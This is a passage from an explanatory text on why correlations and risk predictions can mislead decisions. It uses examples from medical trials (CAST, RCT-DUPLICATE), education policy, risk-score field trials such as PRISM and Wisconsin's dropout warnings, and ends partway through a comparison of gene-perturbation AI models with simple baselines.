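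In November 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration said it would remove its most prominent warning, the boxed warning, from more than 20 hormone products, a decision that divided doctors, as OPB's *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* (2025) reported. The following February the FDA approved new labels for six products, with heart disease, breast cancer and dementia removed from the boxed warning. The Medical Letter, a bulletin for prescribers, predicts that more younger women will take hormones as a result and says that long-term safety data would be welcome. The label changes do not restore the original advice to take hormones to prevent heart disease. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended against using hormones to prevent chronic illness.

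### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

A heart attack often leaves damaged muscle that produces extra beats, and patients with many extra beats are more likely to die. In GISSI-2, an Italian study of 8,676 heart attack survivors, 5.5% of patients with more than ten extra beats an hour died within six months, compared with 2.0% of patients with none. Doctors also had a plausible explanation for the link. As *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts, an extra beat can turn into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping. Several drugs suppressed extra beats, so doctors prescribed them to heart attack survivors to prevent sudden death.

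The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing extra heartbeats with drugs saved lives. It enrolled people who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and who had at least six extra beats an hour. The researchers first gave each patient one of the trial drugs and checked that it suppressed the beats. They then randomly assigned 755 patients to encainide or flecainide and 743 to a placebo.

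The researchers stopped this part of the trial in 1989, after patients had spent an average of ten months in it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the risk of death from an abnormal rhythm as 3.6 times higher on the drugs, and the risk of death from any cause as 2.5 times higher. The full report in 1991 listed 63 deaths on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 on placebo (3.5%), about five extra deaths per 100 patients treated. They continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that trial early too because more patients died on the drug, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

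In an earlier trial, run in 1980, Cowley and colleagues gave a similar drug, lorcainide, to 48 patients with suspected heart attacks and a placebo to 47. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that at six weeks, severe rhythm disturbances appeared in 8% of the lorcainide patients whom the researchers could still examine, compared with 38% on placebo. But nine patients on lorcainide had died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers did not publish the trial until 1993, so doctors prescribing these drugs in the 1980s could not have read about the deaths.

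The case illustrates the difference between a marker, which helps predict an outcome, and a cause, which would change the outcome if someone changed it. Extra beats are a good marker of death after a heart attack because a badly damaged heart is more likely both to produce them and to fail, but suppressing the beats does not repair the damage.

The drugs also killed people. They slow the electrical signals that coordinate the heartbeat, and in damaged muscle this can set off the fatal rhythms they were supposed to prevent. CAST therefore measured the total effect of giving the drugs, including any benefit from suppressing the extra beats and any harm from everything else the drugs do. It could not show whether extra beats contribute to deaths, because that would take a treatment that removes the beats and does nothing else, and doctors do not have one. Structural causal models can represent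 the intervention do(few extra beats), but doctors can only choose do(drug).

A risk model trained on untreated survivors would have made the mistake worse. After the drug eliminated a patient's extra beats, the model would have lowered its estimate of the patient's risk, even though the real risk had more than doubled. Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about a surrogate outcome. Judging a treatment by its effect on a surrogate carries the same danger whenever the surrogate has been shown only to predict the outcome.

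The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the case to argue that doctors should trust statistical evidence over reasoning from mechanisms. Bennett Holman replies that drug companies had strongly influenced the research, so the case is a poor test of either kind of evidence. Whoever is right, a strong correlation and a believable mechanism both favoured the drugs, and following the advice still killed patients.

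Doctors may also have applied the trial's results too broadly. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they extended the results from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence that the drugs harm those patients too.

### Algebra in eighth grade

American pupils traditionally take their first algebra course, Algebra I, in high school. Studies had found that pupils who took it by eighth grade, at about age 13, later took more advanced courses and scored higher. Reformers concluded that schools should teach algebra earlier. The share of eighth graders taking it doubled between 1988 and 2007. In 2008 California's board of education voted to require it for all eighth graders, but the state never put the requirement into effect.

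In *The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra*, Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor (2012) measured both the correlation between taking algebra early and later results, and the effect of taking it early, in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a North Carolina district with more than 100,000 pupils. They first compared pupils in the same tenth of sixth-grade maths scores. Those who took Algebra I by eighth grade scored 0.18 SD higher on the final algebra test than those who took it later, and were 21 percentage points more likely to pass Algebra I, Geometry and Algebra II, the three courses that lead to college.

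In 2002 the district's superintendent, who considered algebra the gateway to later success, had schools move many more pupils into the course. Among pupils with average maths scores, the share taking it by eighth grade rose from 51% to 85% between one year group and the next. In the second-lowest fifth it rose from 18% to 63%. Two years later the district largely reversed the policy. So pupils with the same earlier scores had very different chances of taking algebra early, depending on the year they started school.

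The researchers used these jumps to estimate the effect with the instrumental variable method. Suppose the share of average pupils taking early algebra rises by 34 percentage points, and the average score of the whole group, including pupils whose course did not change, falls by 0.11 SD. If the policy affected only the pupils whom it moved, they account for the entire fall, so their scores fell by an average of about 0.11 / 0.34 = 0.32 SD. The method does not compare pupils who took algebra early with pupils who did not, so the estimate is not biased by schools having picked stronger pupils for early algebra.

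The actual estimate was also a loss of 0.32 SD in test scores. Pupils whom the policy moved into early algebra were 10 percentage points less likely to pass Geometry by the end of eleventh grade, and no more or less likely to pass Algebra II. For test scores, the correlation had the wrong sign even after the researchers adjusted for earlier achievement.

This was not a randomised trial, and at the same time the district stopped busing pupils to integrate its schools and began letting families choose between schools. To check whether those changes were responsible, the researchers looked at Guilford County, which had also accelerated algebra but to their knowledge had made no similar changes. Algebra scores fell slightly more there. In Winston-Salem/Forsyth, where algebra placement had not followed the same pattern, they found no such fall.

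*The Aftermath of Accelerating Algebra* (Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor, 2013), a revised version, covers 194,425 pupils in the state's ten largest districts. It reports a loss of 0.37 SD in algebra scores, but its main estimates no longer show a clear effect on passing Geometry. Pupils were 4 percentage points more likely to pass Algebra I by tenth grade, because many of those who did badly took it again. The journal version (Clotfelter, Ladd and Vigdor, 2015) again reports harm in both Algebra I and Geometry. The evidence for lower algebra scores is therefore stronger than the evidence about later courses.

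The effect also depended on pupils' earlier scores. An analysis that used shifts in placement across all ten districts found that early algebra lowered the chance of passing Geometry by at least 8 percentage points for pupils in the bottom three fifths and raised it for those in the top fifth. The correlation came mostly from pupils whom schools had judged ready for algebra, but the policy extended early algebra to pupils whom schools had been holding back.

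Clotfelter and colleagues think the harm came mainly from pupils missing a year of the maths that algebra builds on. Charlotte-Mecklenburg also used less experienced teachers in the first year as it rushed to staff extra classes, but even on generous assumptions, the increase in novices would have lowered scores by only about 0.01 SD. The results apply only to teaching the usual course earlier. Changing maths teaching in the years before algebra so that more pupils are ready for it might still work.

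### How often observational studies agree with trials

We can't infer much from these three cases about how often advice drawn from correlations fails. They became famous because a trial or natural experiment contradicted what people believed, and few textbooks describe the studies that a later trial confirmed. Tai, Grey and Bolland (2014), in *Results of Observational Studies*, counted 2,007 associations in research summaries from the Nurses' Health Study alone. A fair estimate of the failure rate requires a set of comparisons chosen without regard to their results.

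The best-known attempt to reproduce randomized trials with observational data is RCT-DUPLICATE, a project funded mainly by the FDA. Its team tried to reproduce 32 drug trials using US insurance claims (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023, *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*). For each trial, they selected patients who met the entry rules and had just started one of the drugs being compared. They used more than 100 recorded characteristics to estimate each patient's probability of getting one drug instead of the other, then matched patients on different drugs who had nearly equal probabilities. They registered the plan for each study before looking at how patients on the two drugs had fared.

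The table gives two measures of agreement: the correlation between the database results and the trial results, and the share of pairs in which the two differed by no more than chance would usually produce. It also includes *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a newer review of 106 pairs from 49 studies. Both sets of researchers classed a study as a close match if the records allowed them to reproduce the main features of the trial.

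| | Pairs | Correlation | Differ by no more than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCT-DUPLICATE, all | 32 | 0.82 | 75% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, close matches | 16 | 0.93 | 88% |
| RCT-DUPLICATE, others | 16 | 0.53 | 69% |
| 2026 review, all | 106 | 0.58 | 79% |
| 2026 review, close matches | 62 | 0.83 | 87% |
| 2026 review, others | 44 | not reported | 68% |

So a well-designed observational study of a drug usually gives a result close to the trial's when both are designed to answer the same question. In the 2026 review, estimates from observational studies were also not significantly higher or lower overall than those from trials.

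The figures still somewhat overstate how well database studies match trials. The RCT-DUPLICATE team chose trials that seemed possible to reproduce from insurance claims, and decided what counted as a close match after seeing the results. Imprecise estimates also meet the standard for agreement in the last column more easily. In one kidney disease trial, the drug cut the rate of bad outcomes to 0.61 times that of the comparison group. The database study estimated 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.26, and this counted as agreement even though the database study could not rule out harm. On a stricter test, which asked whether both studies would lead to the same conclusion about statistical significance, only half of the pairs in the 2026 review fully agreed.

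Older reviews, which did not require the observational study to copy a trial, had more mixed results. *Virtual controls as an alternative to randomized controlled trials* cites a comparison of 99 studies on five medical topics in which trials and observational studies had very similar average results. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* analysed 29 reviews of drug research and also found little difference on average. But the two kinds of study differed greatly in 43% of comparisons, and in 18% they differed significantly and pointed in opposite directions. Because errors can cancel out across many treatments, a small average difference does not show that the observational estimate for any one treatment is reliable.

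### Raw correlations, adjusted estimates and trial results

The RCT-DUPLICATE team also published the raw comparisons it made before matching patients on recorded characteristics. These are closer to what a purely predictive model would learn from the same records. The table shows some examples. Each figure is the rate of the main outcome in patients on the drug under study, divided by the rate in the comparison group, so a value below 1 favours the drug.

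| Trial | Condition | Raw | Adjusted | Trial result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEADER | Diabetes | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| EMPA-REG | Diabetes | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| HORIZON-PFT | Osteoporosis | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| ONTARGET | Vascular disease or high-risk diabetes | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1.01 |
| PARADIGM-HF | Heart failure | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| IMPACT | Chronic lung disease | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.85 |

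In LEADER, the drug appeared to cut heart attacks, strokes and deaths by 43% in the raw records, but the reduction in the trial was 13%. Adjustment removed most of the exaggeration. In HORIZON-PFT, a helpful drug looked slightly harmful in the raw records. Across the 30 trials with a combined estimate, adjustment brought the result closer to the trial's in 21 and moved it further away in eight. Even the raw figures come from a careful design that includes only patients who met the trial's entry rules and had just started treatment. A model trained on all the records would not have these safeguards.

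Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured, not from bias. IMPACT and several other trials of lung disease required patients to stop their usual medicine on joining. For some patients, these trials therefore partly measured the effect of stopping a treatment that was working, which doctors rarely do in ordinary care. In other trials, patients started the drug in hospital, where insurance claims do not record it. According to Wang, Tang and colleagues, a later analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE found that these two features and delayed drug effects explained much of the variation in agreement.

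Other disagreements probably come from confounding. Three diabetes trials compared a drug with a placebo. Claims data do not include placebos, so the team compared patients on the drug with patients on an older, much cheaper one. People who get an expensive new drug tend to be wealthier, and insurance claims contain little information about income. In one trial, SAVOR-TIMI, the drug made no difference, but the adjusted claims data showed a 19% reduction in bad outcomes.

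### Predicting trials before they finish

Researchers who know a trial's result may unintentionally choose the analysis that reproduces it. Wang, Tang and colleagues note that all the studies in their review came after the trials they copied. They also cite an earlier analysis of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. Those studies did worse, markedly overestimating how much treatments reduced deaths across 16 comparisons.

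The RCT-DUPLICATE team therefore also predicted the results of seven trials that were still running. Six had reported by April 2026, according to the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026).

| Trial | Raw | Adjusted prediction | Trial result | Differ by no more than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | Yes |
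| PRONOUNCE | 1.70 | 1.35 | 1.28 | Yes |
| SOUL | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.86 | Yes |
| SEPRA | 1.49 | 1.30 | 1.16 | Yes |
| GRADE | 0.97 | 1.01 | 0.79 | No |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.44 | No |

The prediction for SOUL, a trial of a diabetes drug, is the most impressive. The raw records suggested a 46% reduction in heart attacks, strokes and related deaths, the adjusted prediction was 15%, and the trial found 14%. PRONOUNCE is much weaker evidence because it ended early, with a confidence interval so wide (0.59 to 2.79) that almost any prediction would have agreed with it. In COBRRA-VTE, which compared two blood thinners, the prediction favoured the right drug but understated its advantage. In GRADE, another diabetes trial, the prediction missed a real difference between treatments. Six trials are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that observational data can sometimes predict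 an intervention's effect quite accurately before the result is known.

For questions that no trial has answered, the team has proposed that researchers first reproduce a completed trial on a related question and measure the gap between their estimate and the trial's. They then apply the same data and methods to the new question and check whether their conclusion would still hold if the new estimate were off by a similar amount. For example, they might reproduce a trial of a blood thinner after hip replacement, then study the same drug after knee replacement. The method assumes that the gap is similar for both questions, and the team acknowledges that nobody can test this without running the second trial.

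### Smoking and lung cancer

Scientists established without a randomised trial that smoking causes lung cancer. Assigning people to smoke for decades would have been unethical, so they relied on observational studies, beginning with large comparisons of patients in 1950, and on supporting evidence such as the lower risk among people who had quit. The US Surgeon General accepted the conclusion in 1964.

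Some statisticians had objected that a hidden factor, perhaps genetic, might make people both want to smoke and develop cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed how strong such a factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless and the factor multiplies the risk of lung cancer by k. If a share p₁ of smokers and a smaller share p₀ of non-smokers have the factor, the risk of smokers relative to non-smokers is

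[1 + p₁(k − 1)] / [1 + p₀(k − 1)]

However large k is, this never exceeds p₁/p₀. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, so the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, at least 90% of smokers would need to have it, and nobody had found such a factor.

By the same formula, the evidence on hormones was much weaker. Women who did not take the combined hormones had about 1.5 times the heart disease risk of women who did. A factor only twice as common among non-users could produce that difference if it raised the risk about threefold or more, depending on how common it was. Several milder factors, such as poor health and low income, could also produce it together. However, Cornfield's argument deals only with confounding. The hormone studies also missed early heart attacks because they started counting too late, and a large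 ratio would not have ruled out that error.

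## Field evaluations: what deployed risk scores did to outcomes

The hormone, heart drug and algebra cases concerned advice about what to do, but many deployed models help an organisation decide whom to help. The organisation ranks people by their risk of a bad outcome and gives extra attention to those at the top. An accurate ranking can still achieve nothing if the organisation has no effective help to offer, or if the people at the top are not the ones who would benefit from it. Researchers have to compare outcomes with and without the score to find out whether it makes a difference.

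### Emergency admissions in Wales

About half of emergency hospital admissions in England come from 5% of the population, so health services have tried to find these patients early and keep them well enough to stay at home. The Welsh Government commissioned a model called PRISM for this purpose. It predicts each patient's risk of an emergency admission in the coming year from 37 variables covering past hospital and GP care and local deprivation. The theory, according to the trial's protocol, *Predictive risk stratification model*, is that patients at the highest risk need individual case management and the three lower groups need progressively lighter support.

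Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care*, tested PRISM risk scores in 32 general practices with 230,099 patients. In this trial, known as PRISMATIC, every practice began without the scores, and groups of practices received them in random order over about a year. This let the researchers compare practices that had PRISM with those still waiting for it. The scores had an AUC of 0.749, about the same as similar tools, but underestimated risk for high-risk patients.

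Emergency admissions went up after practices received PRISM, and the table shows the adjusted changes. The researchers relied mainly on a logarithmic scale, which stops a few patients with very many admissions from dominating the result.

| Patients | Change in admissions per 1,000 people a year | Change on the logarithmic scale | Change in yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk (80%) | +2 | +0.006 | +£61 |
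| Next 15% | +53 | +0.026 | +£137 |
| Next 4.5% | −35 | +0.061 | +£134 |
| Highest risk (0.5%) | −63 | +0.110 | +£908 |
| Everyone | +5 | +0.011 | +£76 |

Snooks and colleagues report that admissions rose by 1% overall, measured on the logarithmic scale. Emergency department visits rose by 3% and outpatient visits by 5%. Deaths did not differ detectably. In a survey, patients reported slightly better physical health but slightly lower satisfaction with their care. The cost increases for the two highest-risk groups could easily be due to chance.

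The trial is strong evidence that PRISM did not produce the hoped-for fall in admissions. The researchers also conclude that the increase was greatest among the highest-risk patients, but this is less certain because the raw counts for those patients fell slightly.

The researchers suggest that the scores alerted doctors to unmet needs and made them more willing to send patients to hospital. Practices were also paid to review high-risk patients but did not have to start the reviews until they had PRISM, so the trial measured the combined effect of the scores and the paid reviews. Plans to give practices more access to community care teams, which might have offered patients an alternative to hospital, were never carried out.

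For *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* (2021), Evans, Dale and colleagues interviewed 22 doctors and practice managers from 18 of the practices. Most had used PRISM for a few weeks, on fewer than 0.5% of their patients, to qualify for the payments. One doctor recalled that after inviting patients in to write care plans, "we ended up admitting them because we'd seen them and they looked unwell". Evans and colleagues add that patients who received extra attention may have become more worried about their health, and that doctors may have had less time for other patients.

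These explanations apply better to the patients doctors reviewed than to the rest. Nearly two thirds of the extra cost came from the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom practices had little reason to review. Staff at the 32 practices logged in to PRISM only 260 times in total. Crowded appointment books might account for some of the extra cost. A background trend might too, because each practice's months with PRISM came after its months without it and the analysis did not fully remove such a trend.

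The health service had introduced the scores to avoid admissions, but it got more admissions and higher costs. The extra admissions were not necessarily worse for patients, because some of the people admitted may have needed hospital care.

Some of the doctors thought they were reviewing the wrong people. They already knew the patients at the very top of the list, who were receiving all the care available. They thought patients at medium risk had more to gain, but the trial did not test this.

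### School dropout in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin has given its public schools a prediction of whether each pupil in grades 5 to 8 will graduate from high school on time. The predictions come from the Dropout Early Warning System, which uses more than 40 facts about pupils and their schools, including test scores, family income and school size. It labels about 11% of pupils high risk and 6% moderate risk, and the state recommends that schools attend to the high-risk group first. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using data on about 215,000 pupils.

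The predictions ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. About 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and just under 70% of those at high risk. But the scores were poorly calibrated. They consistently understated pupils' chances of graduating, and did so more for white pupils. Among pupils with an actual 80% chance of graduating, white pupils scored around 0.35 and other pupils around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest-scoring pupils would therefore reach white pupils before others equally likely to drop out.

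A high-risk label should lead schools to help a pupil, which would make the forecast less likely to come true. The researchers tested this with a method called regression discontinuity. The system adds a margin of about 0.03 to a pupil's predicted chance of graduating and applies the high-risk label if the result is below 0.785. Pupils just below and just above this cutoff are nearly identical except for the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be an effect of the label.

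Among the 1,888 pupils nearest the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by an estimated 4.8 percentage points compared with the moderate-risk label (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The moderate-risk label raised it by an estimated 2.2 points compared with the low-risk label (−2.7 to 7.1). A gain of 5 points would be valuable, since it is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The method provides little evidence about the pupils at greatest risk, who are far from the cutoff.

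In randomised trials, similar systems have produced small benefits at most. Perdomo and colleagues describe a trial in 73 schools with about 38,000 pupils in three Midwestern states. After a year, chronic absence was slightly less common in schools with an early warning system, but the system had no detectable effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools found the system hard to put into practice. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

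The Wisconsin researchers also asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another on facts about only the pupil's school and district, then tested both on about 40,000 other pupils. Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked at highest risk, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of the 11% whom the school-only model ranked at highest risk.

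The full model is better at finding future dropouts, but using it may not prevent more pupils from dropping out. Suppose the help that schools can offer raises any pupil's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, unless the chance is already above 95%. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, so 11% is about 7,150 pupils, and helping them would produce about 360 more graduates whichever model chose them. The pupils picked by the school-only model also had better attendance and test scores than those picked by the full model, so they may have been closer to graduating and easier to help. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts, and choosing whole schools would also allow help that cannot go to one pupil, such as smaller classes.

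This argument assumes that help works equally well for both groups, and nobody has tested the school-based plan in practice. The plan would also miss struggling pupils in good schools. About 10% of the test pupils were outside the school-only model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. The result also depends on how sharply Wisconsin's districts differ in wealth, and the researchers warn against applying it to places such as New York City.

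### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

If help does not work equally well for everyone, an organisation with limited resources should care about how much it would change each person's outcome. This is the treatment effect for people like them, and it can be ordered quite differently from their risk. Suppose a school can offer a tutor to two of these six invented pupils:

| Pupil | Risk of dropping out without a tutor | Risk with a tutor | Benefit |
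|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 88% | 2 points |
| Ben | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| Carla | 55% | 30% | 25 points |
| Dan | 40% | 20% | 20 points |
| Ella | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| Finn | 5% | 4% | 1 point |

A perfect risk model would give the figures in the second column, and a school that followed it would tutor Ann and Ben. Perhaps Ann works full time and has almost stopped attending, which a tutor cannot change. If the school had 100 pupils like each of the six, tutoring the 200 at highest risk would prevent 7 dropouts, while tutoring the 200 like Carla and Dan would prevent 45. Even tutoring 200 pupils chosen at random would prevent about 19, more than following the perfect risk model.

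A better risk model cannot solve this problem, because the benefit depends on the third column as well as the second, and the third has to come from a trial or a careful observational study.

The same mismatch appeared in a US programme for people claiming unemployment benefit. A model predicted how long each person would stay on benefit, and the programme required those with long predicted spells to attend training and job-search services. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2003 study by Black and colleagues, whose model predicted these spells better than earlier models in other states. But the predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

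### Reminders to renew student aid

American students have to apply for federal financial aid every year, and many miss the recommended deadline. In 2017 and 2018 the City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural research organisation, randomly assigned community college students to receive extra emails and text messages reminding them to renew. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018.

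Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used the experiment to find out which students a college should remind if it could remind only half of them. An obvious choice is the half least likely to apply without a reminder, because they appear to have the most room for improvement and a college could identify them from past records alone.

Nobody had used this rule, but the researchers could estimate what it would have achieved because reminders had been assigned at random. They combined the outcomes of reminded students whom the rule would have selected with those of unreminded students whom it would have left out. They built each rule on one set of students and tested it on others. The table shows the results for 22,192 students in the 2017 experiment, using information available before the semester began.

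| Who gets reminders | Students applying by the deadline | Share of the full benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 36.5% | None |
| The half least likely to apply | about 38.5% | Less than a third |
| A random half | about 40% | Half |
| The half with the largest directly estimated effect | 41.2% | 68% |
| The half with the largest effect according to a simpler model | about 41.6% | About 75% |
| Everyone | about 43% | All |

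Reminding the students at highest risk of not applying was clearly worse than choosing students at random. The opposite rule, reminding those most likely to apply, did well. Athey and colleagues think a text message is a weak push that works best on students who are already close to applying. Students who had dropped out, for example, responded less than those who were still enrolled.

The best rule combined risk predictions with the trial data. Estimating each student's effect directly gave noisy results, because even a large trial contains few students of any particular kind. The simpler model first predicted how likely each student was to apply without a reminder. It then assumed that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same number, where the odds are the chance of applying divided by the chance of not applying. In symbols,

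log odds of applying = α(x) + βt

where α(x) depends on the student's characteristics x, β is the effect of a reminder, and t is 1 for students who get one and 0 for others. If reminders multiplied the odds by 1.5, a student with a 5% chance of applying would rise to about 7%, one with a 50% chance to 60%, and one with a 95% chance to about 97%. The model therefore sends reminders first to students in the middle. Its risk predictions were useful because the trial showed how to convert them into effects.

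Choosing the wrong students mattered little here, because reminders are cheap and the researchers found no sign that they put anyone off, so the college could send them to everyone. The same mistake would matter more to organisations whose help is expensive. Without a trial, the rule of reminding the least likely students would have looked sensible, and checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed the problem.

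Companies face a similar choice when they try to stop customers from leaving. According to Athey and colleagues, Eva Ascarza showed in 2018 that a retention programme did considerably worse when it targeted the customers most likely to leave than when it targeted those for whom its estimated effect was largest. Later marketing studies found similar results.

### When risk is a good stand-in for benefit

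Ranking by risk works if the people at highest risk are also those who would benefit most from help. In the tutoring example, if a tutor removed a third of every pupil's risk, Ann's risk would fall by 30 points, Ben's by about 27 and Finn's by less than 2, so ranking pupils by risk would also rank them by benefit. If a tutor removed the same number of points from everyone, as in the argument about Wisconsin schools, it would not matter which pupils the school chose. In both cases, the school needs evidence about how the effect varies with risk, which a risk score does not provide.

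If tutoring guaranteed graduation, each pupil's benefit would equal their risk of dropping out without it, so the most accurate risk model would also be the best guide to action. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2024) call an action sufficient if it produces the good outcome for everyone. They prove that, when every factor and outcome is yes-or-no, predicting the outcome is the best basis for choosing actions only if a sufficient action exists. Otherwise, measuring something else would be more useful, even if the prediction were perfect.

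One of their examples concerns students who may not return for a second year at college. In a simplified version, students return only if they have enough time to study and have mastered the maths their courses require. Financial aid lets overworked students cut their working hours, while tutoring fixes gaps in maths. Suppose that a quarter of 400 students are overworked and, independently, a quarter lack the maths:

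| | Has the maths | Lacks the maths |
|---|---|---|
| Has time to study | 225 return | 75 leave |
| Overworked | 75 leave | 25 leave |

A perfect forecast would identify all 175 students who are going to leave, but not why they would leave. If the college gave all of them financial aid, it would keep only the 75 whose sole problem was overwork. Asking students about their working hours would predict who leaves less accurately, because it would miss the 75 who have time but lack the maths. But the college could then keep the same students by giving aid to only the 100 who are overworked, so the worse predictor is more useful for deciding whom to aid.

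The proof assumes that the college knows how each factor affects the outcome and could measure any combination of the factors. Real colleges rarely know this much, so they cannot use the theorem to choose what to measure. It does show that a forecast of failure is most limited when people fail for different reasons that need different remedies.

Liu, Raji and colleagues suggest that homelessness prevention may come close to having a sufficient action. In Los Angeles County, researchers have used records from several public services to predict who will become homeless, so that outreach workers can offer them money. If a large payment nearly always prevents homelessness, differences in its effect from person to person hardly matter, and the programme only has to find the people who would otherwise lose their homes. But as in the umbrella example, the decision-maker must already know that the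 action is this effective.

Risk sometimes only partly predicts how much an intervention will help someone. Liu, Raji and colleagues examined data from Cook County, Illinois, where a risk score helped determine which defendants should be supervised while awaiting trial. On average, supervision appeared to reduce missed court dates somewhat more for higher-risk defendants, but the estimated effects were also larger on average for white non-Hispanic defendants than for others. A single risk cutoff would therefore not select the people whose behaviour supervision would change most.

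An organisation may also choose, on moral grounds, to help the people in greatest need first, even if others would benefit more. That is reasonable, but it does not make the help effective. In the tutoring example, a school that cares most about Ann should look for something that works better for her than a tutor.

### Predictions that led to effective help

Some programmes built around predictions have improved outcomes. One of the best supported is MAAPS, which used student data to guide advisers. Liu, Raji and colleagues report that a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found a rise of 7 percentage points in the graduation rate. This is stronger evidence than the Wisconsin estimate, because students were assigned to the programme at random and the effect was statistically significant. The trial also measured graduation itself, whereas the school trial that found slightly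 less absence measured an earlier step.

The result shows that data-driven advising can work, but it comes from one university and does not separate the effect of the data from the effect of the advising. Students might have done as well if advisers had given the same attention to students chosen in a simpler way. PRISMATIC also does not separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the care that followed, and the scores might have led to better outcomes if doctors had had more to offer.

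Doctors can act on early warnings of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because treatments exist. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite one system whose introduction was followed by fewer deaths, though this was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in care could explain part of the improvement. They also describe a widely used sepsis model that missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Even when effective treatment is available, poor predictions can prevent a system from helping.

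Ranking by benefit does not guarantee success either. In an earlier experiment, randomly chosen employment caseworkers received a tool that recommended the programme with the largest estimated effect for each jobseeker, but they largely ignored it. A trial can measure the quality of a tool's advice only if people follow that advice often enough to affect outcomes. To find out what a risk score adds to a programme like MAAPS, researchers would need to give every group the same advising and randomise which advisers see the scores.

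## Laboratory tests: AI models of cells, orbits and simulated organisms

A field evaluation such as the Welsh trial measures a model together with the staff who use it and the help they can offer. In a laboratory, researchers can intervene directly and compare the result with the model's prediction. In a simulation, they also know the mechanism because they wrote it. Researchers have used these advantages to test what AI models have learned about living cells, simulated solar systems and simulated organisms.

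### Switching genes on and off

Cells make RNA copies of the genes they are using, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows how active it is. Biologists call this activity the gene's expression. Several groups have trained large neural networks on expression data from millions of single cells, hoping the networks would learn how genes influence one another. These data are largely observational, but drug developers want to know what happens when someone switches a gene on or off, which experimenters can do with CRISPR-based tools.

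Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these pretrained models and two other neural networks with deliberately simple rules. One test used an experiment on human cancer cells that had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The researchers gave the models all the single-gene results and half of the pairs to learn from, then asked them to predict the other 62 pairs. The simple rule adds the two separate effects:

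expression with A and B raised = expression with A raised + expression with B raised − expression with neither raised

The error was the square root of the summed squared differences between predicted and observed expression across the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule, which uses no data on pairs.

The additive rule must fail where two genes interact, so a more complex model could do better there. The full data contained 5,035 such interactions out of a possible 124,000, and no model identified them better than a rule that always predicts no change. For most genes, three of the pretrained models made the same prediction regardless of which genes the experimenters had altered.

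The researchers also tested the models on genes that were not altered in any of the training data. No neural network consistently beat the simplest rule, which was to predict the average result of all the other experiments. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a study from the drug company Pfizer, likewise found that a simple method outperformed the best neural networks.

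These results show that a vast number of observational records gave the models little usable information about interventions. They do not establish that the difference between observing and intervening caused the failure. The models had some interventional data to learn from, and they may have failed because the measurements were noisy or the experiments too few. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines.

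### How to score a predicted effect

Much of the later debate has been about scoring. Some invented figures for five genes show the difficulty:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 | Gene 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated cells | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Cells with gene X switched off | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction of no change | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of other experiments | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

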